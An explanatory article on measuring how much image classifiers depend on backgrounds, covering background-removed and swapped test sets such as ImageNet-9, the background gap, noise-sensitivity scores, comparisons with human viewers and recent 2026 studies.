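# Testing image classifiers on objects with the background removed or controlled

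## Why remove the background from a test image?

An image classifier is a program that labels the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list of labels. Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks. To train one, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels on a large set of photographs. Researchers then test the network on photographs that were not in the training data and report its accuracy, the share it labels correctly.

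Even high accuracy does not show which part of a photograph a classifier used to reach its answer. Researchers can test this with a background-controlled dataset, a set of test images in which the background has been removed, replaced or held constant. The object is all the pixels that belong to the labelled thing, and the background is every other pixel, so a fence in front of a labelled cow counts as background.

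When someone labels a photograph "cow", the label applies to the whole image and doesn't identify which pixels show the cow. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) argue in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* that a network trained with one label per image therefore doesn't have to separate the object from the scene, because the scene may predict the label just as well.

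### What a classifier can go by

An image feature is any property of a picture that could be used to classify it, such as an outline, the texture of an animal's coat, a patch of brown or grass in the background. Internal features are units or directions inside the network that respond to such properties. The literature often calls both "features", which causes confusion. When several image features predict the same label, the training photographs do not determine which of them the network will use.

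Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position, since every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. It learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once position no longer predicted the shape.

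In real photographs, the background can indicate what an object is, partly because objects tend to appear in particular places. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (Lauer, Schmidt and Võ, 2021) gives the examples of a pot, which is more likely to be in a kitchen than a bathroom, and a fire hydrant, which is more likely to be on a street than in a living room. People learn these regularities too, and in naming experiments they do better when an object appears in a scene where it belongs.

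Photographers' choices also affect which backgrounds appear in a dataset. People favour well-lit pictures with the subject in the centre, as *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) points out, and a dataset can only include places where somebody took a camera. The paper also tests a commercial labelling service on a few photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with near certainty, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. These few photographs are anecdotal evidence, and measuring the effect takes much more work.

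A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. (Geirhos and colleagues use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a feature.) The change in conditions is a distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the test images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives examples such as a tumour detector trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used at another, or a wildlife classifier given pictures from a camera in a new place. A shift can introduce kinds of images that were absent from training, or it can change only the proportions of kinds that were already there.

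Researchers usually make a test set by pooling all the photographs, shuffling them and setting some aside, so grass predicts "cow" as well in the test as it did in training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us".

### Cows and camels, with invented numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues pose a thought experiment in which a network trains on pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network fails on cows on a sandy beach because it has learned to distinguish green landscapes from beige ones. The example below uses invented numbers to show why the ordinary test would miss this.

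A test set might contain 100 photographs of cows, 95 on grass and five on sand, and 100 of camels, 95 on sand and five on grass. The training photographs had the same mix. One classifier uses only the ground and labels grass "cow" and sand "camel". It gets 95 cows and 95 camels right, so its accuracy is 95%. Another classifier uses only the animal. It mislabels five cows and five camels, perhaps because those animals are far away or half hidden, so its accuracy is also 95%.

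Examining the errors on these photographs would distinguish the two classifiers, because all ten of the ground-only classifier's mistakes are animals on unusual ground. But this requires a record of the ground in every photograph. The accuracy figure isn't enough, because it averages over all types of ground. Ten photographs are enough only because the two classifiers are such extreme cases. They would be too few to identify a classifier that relies on the ground only a little.

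Suppose an editor cuts out each animal and pastes it onto the ground from a photograph of the other species, so that 95 cows stand on sand and five on grass, while 95 camels stand on grass and five on sand. The ground-only classifier now gets five cows and five camels right, or 10 out of 200 (5%). The animal-only classifier stays at 95%, assuming the editing itself doesn't reduce its accuracy.

If we then replace the ground with plain white, the ground-only classifier loses the information it uses, but it must still output a label, as any standard classifier must. Its labels may be random, or they may all be "camel" because white is closer to sand than to grass. Either way, it should label about 100 of the 200 images correctly, or 50%. The animal-only classifier again scores 95%.

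The classifier scores 50% when it has lost its evidence and 5% when its evidence points to the wrong class. A report that a model "fails without its usual background" could describe either result.

### How the pictures are made, and what each kind is for

The editing begins with a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. The crudest mask is a rectangle. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) used the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so its object pictures kept some background in the corners. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), which built the ImageNet-9 test sets from the same collection, used an algorithm that traces the object's edge.

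The fill is whatever replaces the removed background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) uses black, white and a noise pattern, while *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) uses flat grey. A composite is an image made by pasting the cut-out object onto another background.

Replacing the background with a blank fill tests whether the classifier can name the object without help from its surroundings. The fill must be completely blank, because even a blurred pasture is still green, and Xiao and colleagues note that blurred backgrounds keep some connection with the right label. White has a different drawback, which is that the network was never trained on pictures like a cow on pure white. The invented training set did include a few cows on sand, so swapping in a sand background changes only how common that combination is.

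**Swapping backgrounds across classes** tests whether a background typical of another class leads the classifier to mislabel the object. The score depends on how the new backgrounds are chosen. If each animal gets ground from the other species, the ground-only classifier scores 5%. If the editor draws the ground at random from all 200 photographs, half the animals get ground typical of their own species, and the same classifier scores about 50%.

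**A background swapped within the class** puts each cow on the ground from another cow's photograph. The mix of grass and sand stays the same, so the ground-only classifier still gets 95%, and the swap shows how much the editing itself affects accuracy. Composites can have rough edges and traces of the old background, as Xiao and colleagues warn, and these flaws might cause a fall in accuracy between an untouched photograph and a composite. Comparing two composites helps because both have the flaws. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes this comparison on single pictures, pairing a within-class swap with a random one only when the object's pixels, place, scale and class are the same in both. Li checks the effect of pasting more directly, by putting the object back on its own surroundings and seeing whether the number of correct answers changes.

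**A background with the object removed** shows how much the surroundings alone reveal about the object. The experimenter scores the classifier's answer against the animal that was removed, so the ground-only classifier gets 95% and the animal-only classifier, which has no animal to go on, gets about 50%. Removing an object without leaving clues is difficult. A black rectangle shows the object's size, and a black silhouette also shows its shape. In one of their image sets, Xiao and colleagues fill the hole with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture, though they warn that the size of the patch may still be recognisable. They decided against software that fills the gap using what it has learned from other pictures, because it might fill the hole in a flower photograph with an insect. Bersch and colleagues do use such software, with a person supervising the results.

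These object-free pictures have two uses. Researchers can test a classifier trained on whole photographs on them, to measure how much information about the label it gets from backgrounds. They can also train a new network on the pictures, as Zhu and colleagues did, to measure how much of that information the dataset's backgrounds contain, whether or not any other classifier uses it. Dataset makers can use this second method to check their own images. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which describes a collection of 3.1 million images, trained networks on almond pictures in their original form, with a uniform blue background, and with the almonds removed, to see whether the backgrounds carried hints about the label.

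**Objects photographed on a plain background** need no mask. An object alone on a plain background, usually white, grey or black, is an isolated object, whether an editor or a photographer put it there. Bracci and colleagues chose animal pictures with similar backgrounds, such as a polar bear and a gorilla on much the same greyish one, so that the background could not help to identify the animal. The Massive Memory dataset, which contains photographs of everyday objects on white, is a much larger example.

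Such pictures test the same thing as images with a blank fill, and they have no cut edges or leftover scraps of scenery. But there is no second photograph of the same teapot in a kitchen for comparison, so when accuracy is low, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing kitchen or the teapots themselves are difficult to classify.

### Three claims that "relies on the background" can mean

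Someone who writes that a classifier does or does not rely on the background may have any of these in mind:

- The object is enough for the right answer.
- The background is enough for the right answer.
- The background changes the answer when both are present.

Blank fills and isolated objects test the claim about the object, object-free pictures test the claim that the background suffices, and swaps test the claim that the background changes the answer. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another, as two more invented classifiers show. The ground-first classifier uses the ground unless it is blank, in which case it uses the animal. The animal-first classifier uses the animal, or the ground if there is no animal. Each makes the same mistakes as before about the animals and the ground.

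| Invented classifier | Original photographs | White fill | Object removed | Ground from the other species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground only | 95% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Animal only | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Ground first | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Animal first | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The ground-first and animal-first classifiers have identical scores on every test before the swap, where their scores differ by 90 points. So a model that names isolated objects well may still ignore the object in an ordinary photograph, and a model that can guess "cow" from an empty field may ignore the field when a cow is standing in it. The swap can't distinguish the ground-only classifier from the ground-first one, because both score 5% on it, although only the ground-first classifier can recognise a cow.

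Real networks presumably combine evidence from the object and the background rather than switch between them, so the table leaves out a possible case. A network might fail to recognise a distant brown shape on white, and fail to identify a cow from the pasture alone, but get the right answer when given both. Xiao and colleagues put photographs like this, where the network needs both the object and the background, in a separate category.

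A classifier's dependence on the background may not be a fault. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tests image-search systems by changing only what lies outside the object. Its score measures how much a system depends on the context, but not whether that context is spurious, and tests that swap or fill the background have the same limitation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. Grass may be a good guide to cows for a classifier that will only ever receive pictures from a single dairy farm, but it is a poor one for a classifier that will have to deal with beaches.

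## How do you measure a classifier's reliance on the background?

The invented cow and camel classifiers either used the ground or ignored it. Real networks may use it a little, so researchers need to measure how much. They developed the main measures between 2016 and 2022 on older networks, whose scores are now only of historical interest. The next section covers tests of newer classifiers by Bersch and colleagues, Li, and others.

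### The versions of ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues made ImageNet-9 by merging 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They needed broad classes because too few ImageNet images had boxes drawn around the object to fill the original classes. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for a total of 4,050 test images.

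The set comes in its original form and in seven altered versions. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, which Xiao and colleagues trained on unaltered photographs of the nine classes. (They used a larger training set for this, about four times the size of the standard one.)

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
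| Original | Kept | Kept | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B | Replaced by a black rectangle | Kept | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Replaced by a rectangle of copied background | Kept | 43.6% |
| No-FG | Replaced by a black silhouette | Kept | 55.8% |
| Only-FG | Kept | Replaced by black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | Replaced by one from a random picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | Replaced by one from a random class | 75.6% |
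| Mixed-Next | Kept | Replaced by one from the next class on the list | 71.2% |

In the two versions with rectangles, the cut follows the annotators' box, and in the other five it follows the object's traced outline. Xiao and colleagues also checked the test pictures by hand, removing bad outlines and "object-free" pictures that still showed an object, such as a second dog that had no box. The three Mixed versions take their new backgrounds from Only-BG-T, where the original object has already been removed.

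### The background gap

The measure that other researchers have taken up most from this work is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For the ResNet-50 in the table, the difference is 89.9% − 75.6% = 14.3 percentage points, or about 580 of the 4,050 test pictures. This is a net figure because a few pictures may go from wrong to right when the background changes.

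Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would probably overstate the classifier's reliance on the background. Accuracy drops by 20.7 points between the two, but 6.4 of those points are lost when the object is moved to another background of its own class. Rough edges and other side effects of the editing probably account for much of the 6.4, but they may not account for all of it. The classes are so broad that a seabird can end up in a wood, which still counts as a "bird" background.

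How much a network appears to rely on the background depends on which test sets are compared. Xiao and colleagues also tested a second network, a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. It lost 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, almost as many as the first network. But its background gap was only 6.0 points, less than half the first network's 14.3, because most of its loss had already occurred on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class.

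Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for the second network's smaller gap, but they call the cause an open question. The first was that distinguishing 1,000 classes, many of which share a habitat, forces a network to rely on the object. They trained networks on the same photographs with between nine and 144 labels, and the finest labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. The second was the amount of training data, but increasing it made no noticeable difference to the gap.

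Training on Mixed-Rand removed the gap. A network trained this way scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so the background's class made almost no difference to its accuracy. But it did worse on ordinary photographs, labelling 73.2% of the originals correctly, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the same number of unaltered photographs. Some of that difference may be due to the crude composites it trained on, and some to no longer using the background as a clue, which does help on ordinary photographs.

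If Mixed-Rand draws backgrounds equally from all nine classes, about one image in nine gets a background from its own class. Mixed-Next always uses a background from a wrong class, and using it instead of Mixed-Rand increases the first network's gap from 14.3 to 18.7 points. Gaps from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, particularly if the datasets have different numbers of classes.

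Researchers still use ImageNet-9. For example, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies it to 72 classifiers. But papers don't always report the same difference. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares ways of training a backbone, the pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers. For each backbone, it trains a linear readout, a simple classifier that works on the backbone's fixed output. From the originals to Mixed-Rand, the paper's own method loses 17.2 points and a rival called SigLIP loses 18.1, so the new method looks more robust. From the originals to Mixed-Same, they lose 6.0 and 7.0 points. The background gap, which is the difference between the two losses, is about 11.3 points for the new method and 11.1 for SigLIP, so the new method is at best tied with SigLIP. Its smaller loss on Mixed-Rand comes from the step between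 the originals and Mixed-Same, where the class of the background stays the same.

### Do more accurate networks rely on the background less?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks tend to rely less on the background. Among the networks they list that were trained on all of ImageNet, the background gap is 13.6 points for the least accurate, MobileNet-v3 (67.9% on ImageNet's own test), and 7.8 for the most accurate, DPN-92 (80.0%). Among networks trained on the nine classes only, the gap falls from 22.0 points for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, to 13.0 for the most accurate. The trend is loose, since the smallest gap, 6.0, belongs to the ResNet-50 described above, which is less accurate than two of the networks with larger gaps.

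The more accurate networks were also better at labelling pictures with no object in them. AlexNet got 41.5% on Only-BG-T, and the most accurate of the nine-class networks got 45.7%. Among the networks trained on all of ImageNet, MobileNet-v3 got 15.7% and DPN-92 got 20.6%. So "relies on the background less" is false of the more accurate networks in this sense, which is one of three the phrase can have. It is true in another sense, because a misleading background was less likely to change their answer when an object was present.

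Xiao and colleagues see two possible reasons for the rising scores on object-free pictures. Networks may need the background to reach their reported accuracy, or something in their design or training may push them to use backgrounds they could do without. Removing the reliance would lower accuracy in the first case but might not in the second. Their data are consistent with both explanations, although the shrinking gap gives some hope for the second.

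### What the background gives away by itself

Xiao and colleagues measured how much information the backgrounds contain by training a network on each of the three object-free versions. These networks labelled between 42% and 49% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. On object-free pictures of the kind they had trained on, they scored 50% with copied background in place of the object, 54% with a black rectangle and 71% with a black silhouette. The 71% is a poor measure of background information because the silhouette still shows the object's shape.

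Xiao and colleagues estimated how much the size of the rectangles reveals about the label by testing two networks on the object-free pictures. A network trained on objects against black, which had never seen a real background, got about 23%. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the backgrounds don't predict the label, got about 15%. Some of the 50% and 54% is therefore due to size, but most of the accuracy above chance seems to come from the background.

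Zhu and colleagues had earlier used the same idea on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. They trained one copy of AlexNet on whole photographs, another on objects cropped out along their bounding boxes, and a third on photographs with the bounding boxes blacked out. For the third, they discarded training pictures in which the object took up more than half the frame, which left 289,031 of 1.28 million. They tested each network on every kind of picture.

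| Trained on | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

The 14.4% in the bottom corner is 144 times the chance rate, so the backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label. The ordinary network, trained on whole photographs, got only 3.8% on the same pictures. These two scores might suggest that ordinary training picks up about a quarter of the information in the backgrounds, but they don't establish it.

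The bottom row is a reason to interpret these accuracies with caution. The background network's accuracy falls from 14.4% to 4.3% on whole photographs, even though they still contain all the scenery it trained on. It had learned from backgrounds with a black patch in the middle, so photographs without the patch are unfamiliar to it. The ordinary network had never seen such a patch, so its 3.8% accuracy may reflect the unfamiliar images as much as how little it uses the background.

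The object network, trained on fewer than half as many pictures, did slightly better on objects (60.8%) than the ordinary network did on whole photographs (58.2%). This doesn't quite show that backgrounds hinder classification, because cropping also makes the object fill the frame, so the network no longer has to find it.

Zhu and colleagues also added the outputs of the object and background networks, giving each network its own part of the test photograph. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.8%. The background network identifies one picture in seven by itself, but adding it to the object network gained only about one more picture in a hundred, presumably because it mostly helps with pictures that the object network already classifies correctly.

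### Looking at one picture at a time

An average can't show which pictures depend on the background, so Xiao and colleagues compared a network's answers on three versions of each test picture: the original, the Mixed-Rand composite and the object-free version. If the network was right on the original and wrong on the composite, they counted the picture as requiring its background. For a network trained on the original pictures, 35% of the test set met this condition. In another 3%, the background misled the network, which was wrong on the original and right on the composite.

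"Requires" is too strong a word for the 35%. Each picture got only one random background, so a wrong answer could mean that the new background misled the network, not that the network needed the old one. Editing the pictures also causes some of the errors. This network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the background still has the right class. Perhaps a third of the 35%, then, is due more to cutting and pasting, or to losing one particular scene, than to the kind of background.

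The most quoted number from the paper is larger still. Xiao and colleagues asked, for each object, whether there was any background in their collection that would make the network answer with the background's class. For 87.5% of the objects there was. (The published version rounds this to 88%.)

This is a worst-case measure, which is easy to mistake for an error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong background changes the answer once in every 100 tries, and that an experimenter tries 200 backgrounds on each object. If the tries are independent, the chance that none of them changes the answer is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The experimenter would report that 87% of objects "can be misclassified by changing the background", although any single change does so 1% of the time. Adding more backgrounds to the collection can raise this percentage but not lower it, even if the network stays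 the same.

Some real backgrounds mislead the network far more often than others, so they can't be treated as independent tries. Most insect backgrounds misled the ResNet-50 on few objects, but a small number misled it on many. The most effective one made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects, and trying every insect background on each object raised this to 67%.

Mixed-Rand gives a more typical error rate, because each object gets one background, without a search for one that causes an error. The ResNet-50 was wrong on 24.4% of these pictures, and on 10.1% even when the backgrounds came from the object's own class. The 87.5% figure would be relevant if an opponent could choose the background for each object, or if someone wanted a guarantee that no background in a given collection would cause an error. It isn't a typical error rate for uses such as a camera in a forest,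 where nobody chooses the backgrounds to cause errors.

### Adding noise to one region

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, made one region of the picture at a time harder to see, rather than replacing the background entirely as swaps and fills do. They tested each network with random noise added to the object's pixels, then with noise added to the background's pixels instead. They used seven strengths of noise and repeated each test ten times per picture. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes such as truck, ship, cat and frog, and hired workers drew a mask for every object. To compare very different backbones fairly, they trained a linear readout for each on the ten classes, and every one classified more than 90% of clean pictures correctly.

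If noise on the object does more damage than noise on the background, the network presumably depends more on the object. But the plain difference between the two accuracies is a poor measure, because a network that copes with noise very well, or very badly, has little room for a difference. Moayeri and colleagues divide by the room available. Let O be the accuracy with noise on the object, B the accuracy with noise on the background, and M the average of the two. Then

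relative foreground sensitivity = (B − O) / (2 × min(M, 1 − M))

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. The bottom line is the largest difference possible for a given average. If M is 0.8, B can be at most 1.0, so O must be at least 0.6, and the difference can't exceed 0.4, which is 2 × (1 − 0.8). When M is below one half, the limit is instead that O can't fall below zero, which gives 2 × M. The score runs from −1, where only noise on the background does damage, to 1, where only noise on the object does. Zero means that both do equal damage.

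Two hypothetical networks show the effect of dividing by the largest possible difference. The first scores 90% with noise on the background and 70% with noise on the object. Its average is 80%, so the largest possible difference is 0.4 and its relative sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The second scores 60% and 40%, which is also a difference of 0.2. But its average is 50%, so the largest possible difference is 1.0 and its relative sensitivity is only 0.2.

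Moayeri and colleagues were surprised to find that adversarial training, in which a network trains on pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, made ResNets depend less on the object relative to the background. These networks had the lowest scores of any group, followed by SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. Xiao and colleagues had already found that adversarial training did not reduce the background gap, so it does not solve the problem by either measure.

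A network's relative sensitivity can also fall because it has learned to recognize objects through noise, which raises O, even if it uses the background no more than before. If the first invented network improved from 70% to 85% with noise on the object and stayed at 90% with noise on the background, its score would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. Moayeri and colleagues also tested networks with the backgrounds turned plain grey, and the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. Because this test adds no noise and leaves the object untouched, the result supports the view that these networks used the background more.

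They also compared ResNets with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let each patch influence the others. As the noise got stronger, the transformers' relative sensitivity to the object rose, while the ResNets' sensitivity hardly changed. The results also varied greatly with the class of object. For ships, noise on the background often did more damage than noise on the ship.

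High accuracy is a weak guide to how much a network uses the background. All the readouts were accurate on clean pictures, but their sensitivities differed widely. For example, the largest models in the ViT and DeiT transformer families classified 99.6% and 99.7% of clean pictures correctly, yet the DeiTs were much less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than the ViTs.

Backgrounds are often larger than objects, so noise of equal strength per pixel adds more total noise to the background, which could skew any such test. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal total noise in both regions and found nearly the same trends. But a noisy pasture, like a blurred one, is still greenish, so the score shows how much a degraded background hurts a network's performance but doesn't show how the network would respond to a wrong background.

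### People and networks on the same pictures

To judge whether a classifier relies heavily on the background, several researchers have compared it with people. Zhu and colleagues merged ImageNet's classes into 127 and asked volunteers to name 256 pictures, spending about two minutes on each. When only the object was visible, the volunteers got 81% right, compared with 75% for an AlexNet trained on objects. They got 18% right from the background alone, while an AlexNet trained on backgrounds got 42%.

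Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that people and networks recognise things in different ways, but the second network was trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures with black rectangles in them, and the volunteers had no such practice. The comparison shows that backgrounds contain clues that people don't pick up without practice, but it doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on those clues more than people do.

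Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer test in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*. They cut out objects of 27 kinds, such as bathtubs, mailboxes and speedboats, and pasted each onto one of three backgrounds: plain white ("segmented"), a scene where the object is common ("congruent"), or a scene where it is out of place ("incongruent"). They analysed the answers of 38 people, who saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, then a scrambled picture to interrupt processing, and then chose from a list of the 27 names. Nobody saw the same object twice, and the objects changed backgrounds from person to person, so an easily recognised object couldn't favour one condition.

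People did best with white backgrounds, less well with congruent ones and worst with incongruent ones. The test statistic for the comparisons with white is the highest possible with 38 people, so every one of them did better on white than on either kind of scene.

Seijdel and colleagues showed the same kinds of pictures to seven ResNets with between 6 and 152 layers, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. Like people, the networks did worst on incongruent backgrounds. But they did at least as well on congruent backgrounds as on white ones, whereas people did worse with any scene behind the object. The 6-layer network did clearly better with a congruent background than with a white one.

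These results appear as graphs, without percentages. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (2021) reports that, in a similar comparison, VGG-16, a 2014 network, lost 27 points of accuracy when objects moved from a congruent to an incongruent scene. People had lost 13 and 14 points in two earlier experiments with the same scenes.

The people in Seijdel's experiment saw each picture only briefly, and the size of the effect depends on such conditions. In a pilot study with larger, computer-generated objects in the centre of the picture, people did equally well on congruent and incongruent backgrounds. Seijdel and colleagues suggest that the objects' size and artificial look made them easier to tell from the scene. In the main experiment, the networks had an advantage over people because the objects in their pictures were larger and always in the centre.

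The main finding was that the drop in performance from congruent to incongruent backgrounds was greatest in the networks with 6 and 10 layers and shrank as layers were added. The deepest networks were less affected by what the background was, or whether there was one. Noise on the object lowered scores modestly when the background was congruent and severely when it was incongruent, so a congruent background could partly compensate for an object that was hard to see. Noise on an incongruent background improved scores, which suggests that the background had been interfering with recognition.

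In a second experiment, Seijdel and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 34 layers from scratch on about 9,000 pictures of birds, elephants, horses and zebras. Some networks trained on whole photographs and others on animals cut out from the background. The 6-layer network was more accurate with cut-outs throughout training, but for the deeper networks this advantage soon disappeared. Seijdel and colleagues conclude that a deep enough network in effect separates the object from the scene, without any part designed to do so.

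Depth may not be the cause, because the deeper networks were also better at the task in general. The 6-layer network's accuracy on the unaltered test pictures was so low that the researchers had to restrict one of their analyses to pictures that each network classified correctly. The apparent effect of depth could be the same loose trend that Xiao and colleagues found between accuracy and the background gap. Separating the effects of depth and accuracy would require shallow and deep networks that were equally accurate, but these seven networks differed in accuracy.

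## Which backgrounds mislead today's classifiers, and by how much?

Two 2026 preprints report the most recent measurements. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 networks on backgrounds that suit the object less and less, and Li tested 40 on every combination of eight objects and eight backgrounds. The networks are all publicly available, and some are ten years old. Neither study included large chat models that accept images, so the results may not hold for them.

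### Backgrounds further and further from the object

Bersch and colleagues removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, chose 260 of the resulting empty scenes, and pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes onto them. This gave 953,862 composites, a collection they call ImageNet-OOC1k.

To put the composites in order, they needed a distance between an object and a background. They used the class of the object that the background had originally contained. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar lists. For two classes with lists u and v,

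distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between u and v

This distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated the distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes by their distance from the background's original class. If a field once contained a hen, for example, other birds would be near the top of its ranking.

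All 35 networks did worse as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 furthest classes than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Both groups are composites, so the side effects of cutting and pasting should largely cancel out.

Some of the fall might come from the objects, if those far from their backgrounds were smaller or harder to recognise. Bersch and colleagues found that size and position hardly varied with distance. When they also allowed for differences in difficulty between individual cut-outs and between backgrounds, the average fall shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the mismatch's effect. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, allowing for visible edges around the object made almost no difference.

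The distance is a bigger problem because it comes from the same kind of network it is used to test. To check for circularity, Bersch and colleagues built new distances from three backbones trained without labels, each with an added linear readout trained on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 12.5 points.

But with three other measures of distance, average accuracy fell at first and then rose again. The first measure used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into categories. The second compared the class names using the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The third compared example pictures of each class directly. With the second and third measures, average accuracy ended higher than it began.

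The preprint's evidence supports only the claim that accuracy falls as the background gets further from the object in the space that classifiers use to tell classes apart. Its title uses the term "semantic distance", which suggests distance in meaning, but Bersch and colleagues have not tested whether this distance matches human judgements of similarity. Someone who picks an "unrelated" background by eye therefore can't assume that it will be difficult.

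The trend is also an average over very different backgrounds, and for 76 of the 260, accuracy tended to rise with distance. The strongest falls were mostly on natural scenes, while the exceptions were more often places such as roads, rooms and yards. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that this is because fewer kinds of object belong in a natural scene.

### Objects without scenes, and scenes without objects

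Bersch and colleagues also tested the same networks on objects with black, white and noise backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs and differed little among the three backgrounds. The drop combines the effect of losing clues from the scene with the effect of how unfamiliar objects look on these backgrounds.

With the object removed, six representative networks labelled an average of 13.3% of the scenes with the missing object's class, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. The AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on whole photographs scored 3.8%. The difference fits the suspicion that AlexNet scored lower partly because its test pictures contained black rectangles, but it could also be because the six networks are much newer.

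About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one, compared with the 3% that Bersch and colleagues would expect by chance. So a network that can't identify the missing bird may still answer with a similar one. Some of the other "wrong" answers described what was left in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coast or "valley" for mountains.

### Eight objects on eight backgrounds

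Li took objects and backgrounds from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. The eight objects are car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train, and the eight backgrounds are sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds. Li used 100 cut-outs of each object and 100 crops of each background, and placed every cut-out once on each kind of background, at the same size and in the centre of the picture.

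The classifiers produce a probability for each ImageNet class, and Li adds up the probabilities of the classes that belong to each object. The object with the largest total is the classifier's answer. There are eight objects, so random guessing would be right one time in eight.

The table shows how accuracy changed when the same cut-outs were placed on a real background instead of plain grey, averaged over 20 of the classifiers. The last column is the average over all eight backgrounds.

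| Object | ImageNet classes that count as correct | Mildest background | Worst background | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 9 | Sea, −9.4 points | Concrete wall, −21.0 | −14.2 |
| Bus | 3 | Tree, −3.7 | Concrete wall, −16.0 | −9.1 |
| Dog | 118 | Snow or sea, +0.4 | Building, −2.1 | −0.4 |
| Truck | 7 | Sky, −0.5 | Sea, −21.4 | −9.6 |
| Cat | 7 | Concrete wall, −2.0 | Grass, −23.9 | −14.0 |
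| Airplane | 1 | Clouds, −4.2 | Building, −51.3 | −29.8 |
| Horse | 1 | Tree, −0.8 | Concrete wall, −14.5 | −8.0 |
| Train | 1 | Building, +1.3 | Sea, −3.8 | −1.9 |

Accuracy on dogs hardly changes with any background, while accuracy on airplanes drops 51 points against buildings and only 4 against clouds. An overall figure for the effect of the background would hide most of this variation.

The scoring probably explains some of the stability in accuracy on dogs. ImageNet has 118 classes that count as "dog", so a background could make a classifier mistake a terrier for a spaniel without lowering its score, whereas only one class counts as "airplane". But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because trains also have only one class and accuracy on them barely changes either.

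Another possible explanation is that unusual combinations of object and background are harder, which fits the results for cats but not for airplanes. A concrete wall appears in 45% of COCO's cat photographs and lowers accuracy by 2 points, while grass appears in 5% and lowers it by 24. Buildings appear in 37% of airplane photographs and snow in only 1%, yet buildings lower accuracy by 51 points and snow by 30. (These shares are an imperfect guide, since the building could be anywhere in the photograph, and the classifiers trained mainly on other collections.) The other objects that a background appears with may matter more. Buildings appear in 69% of COCO's bus photographs, so a classifier could treat a building behind an airplane as evidence for a bus.

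The 64 combinations lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points compared with plain grey, and accuracy on the composites was only about 50%. So the classifiers probably misidentified around four in ten objects even on grey, where the background wasn't misleading.

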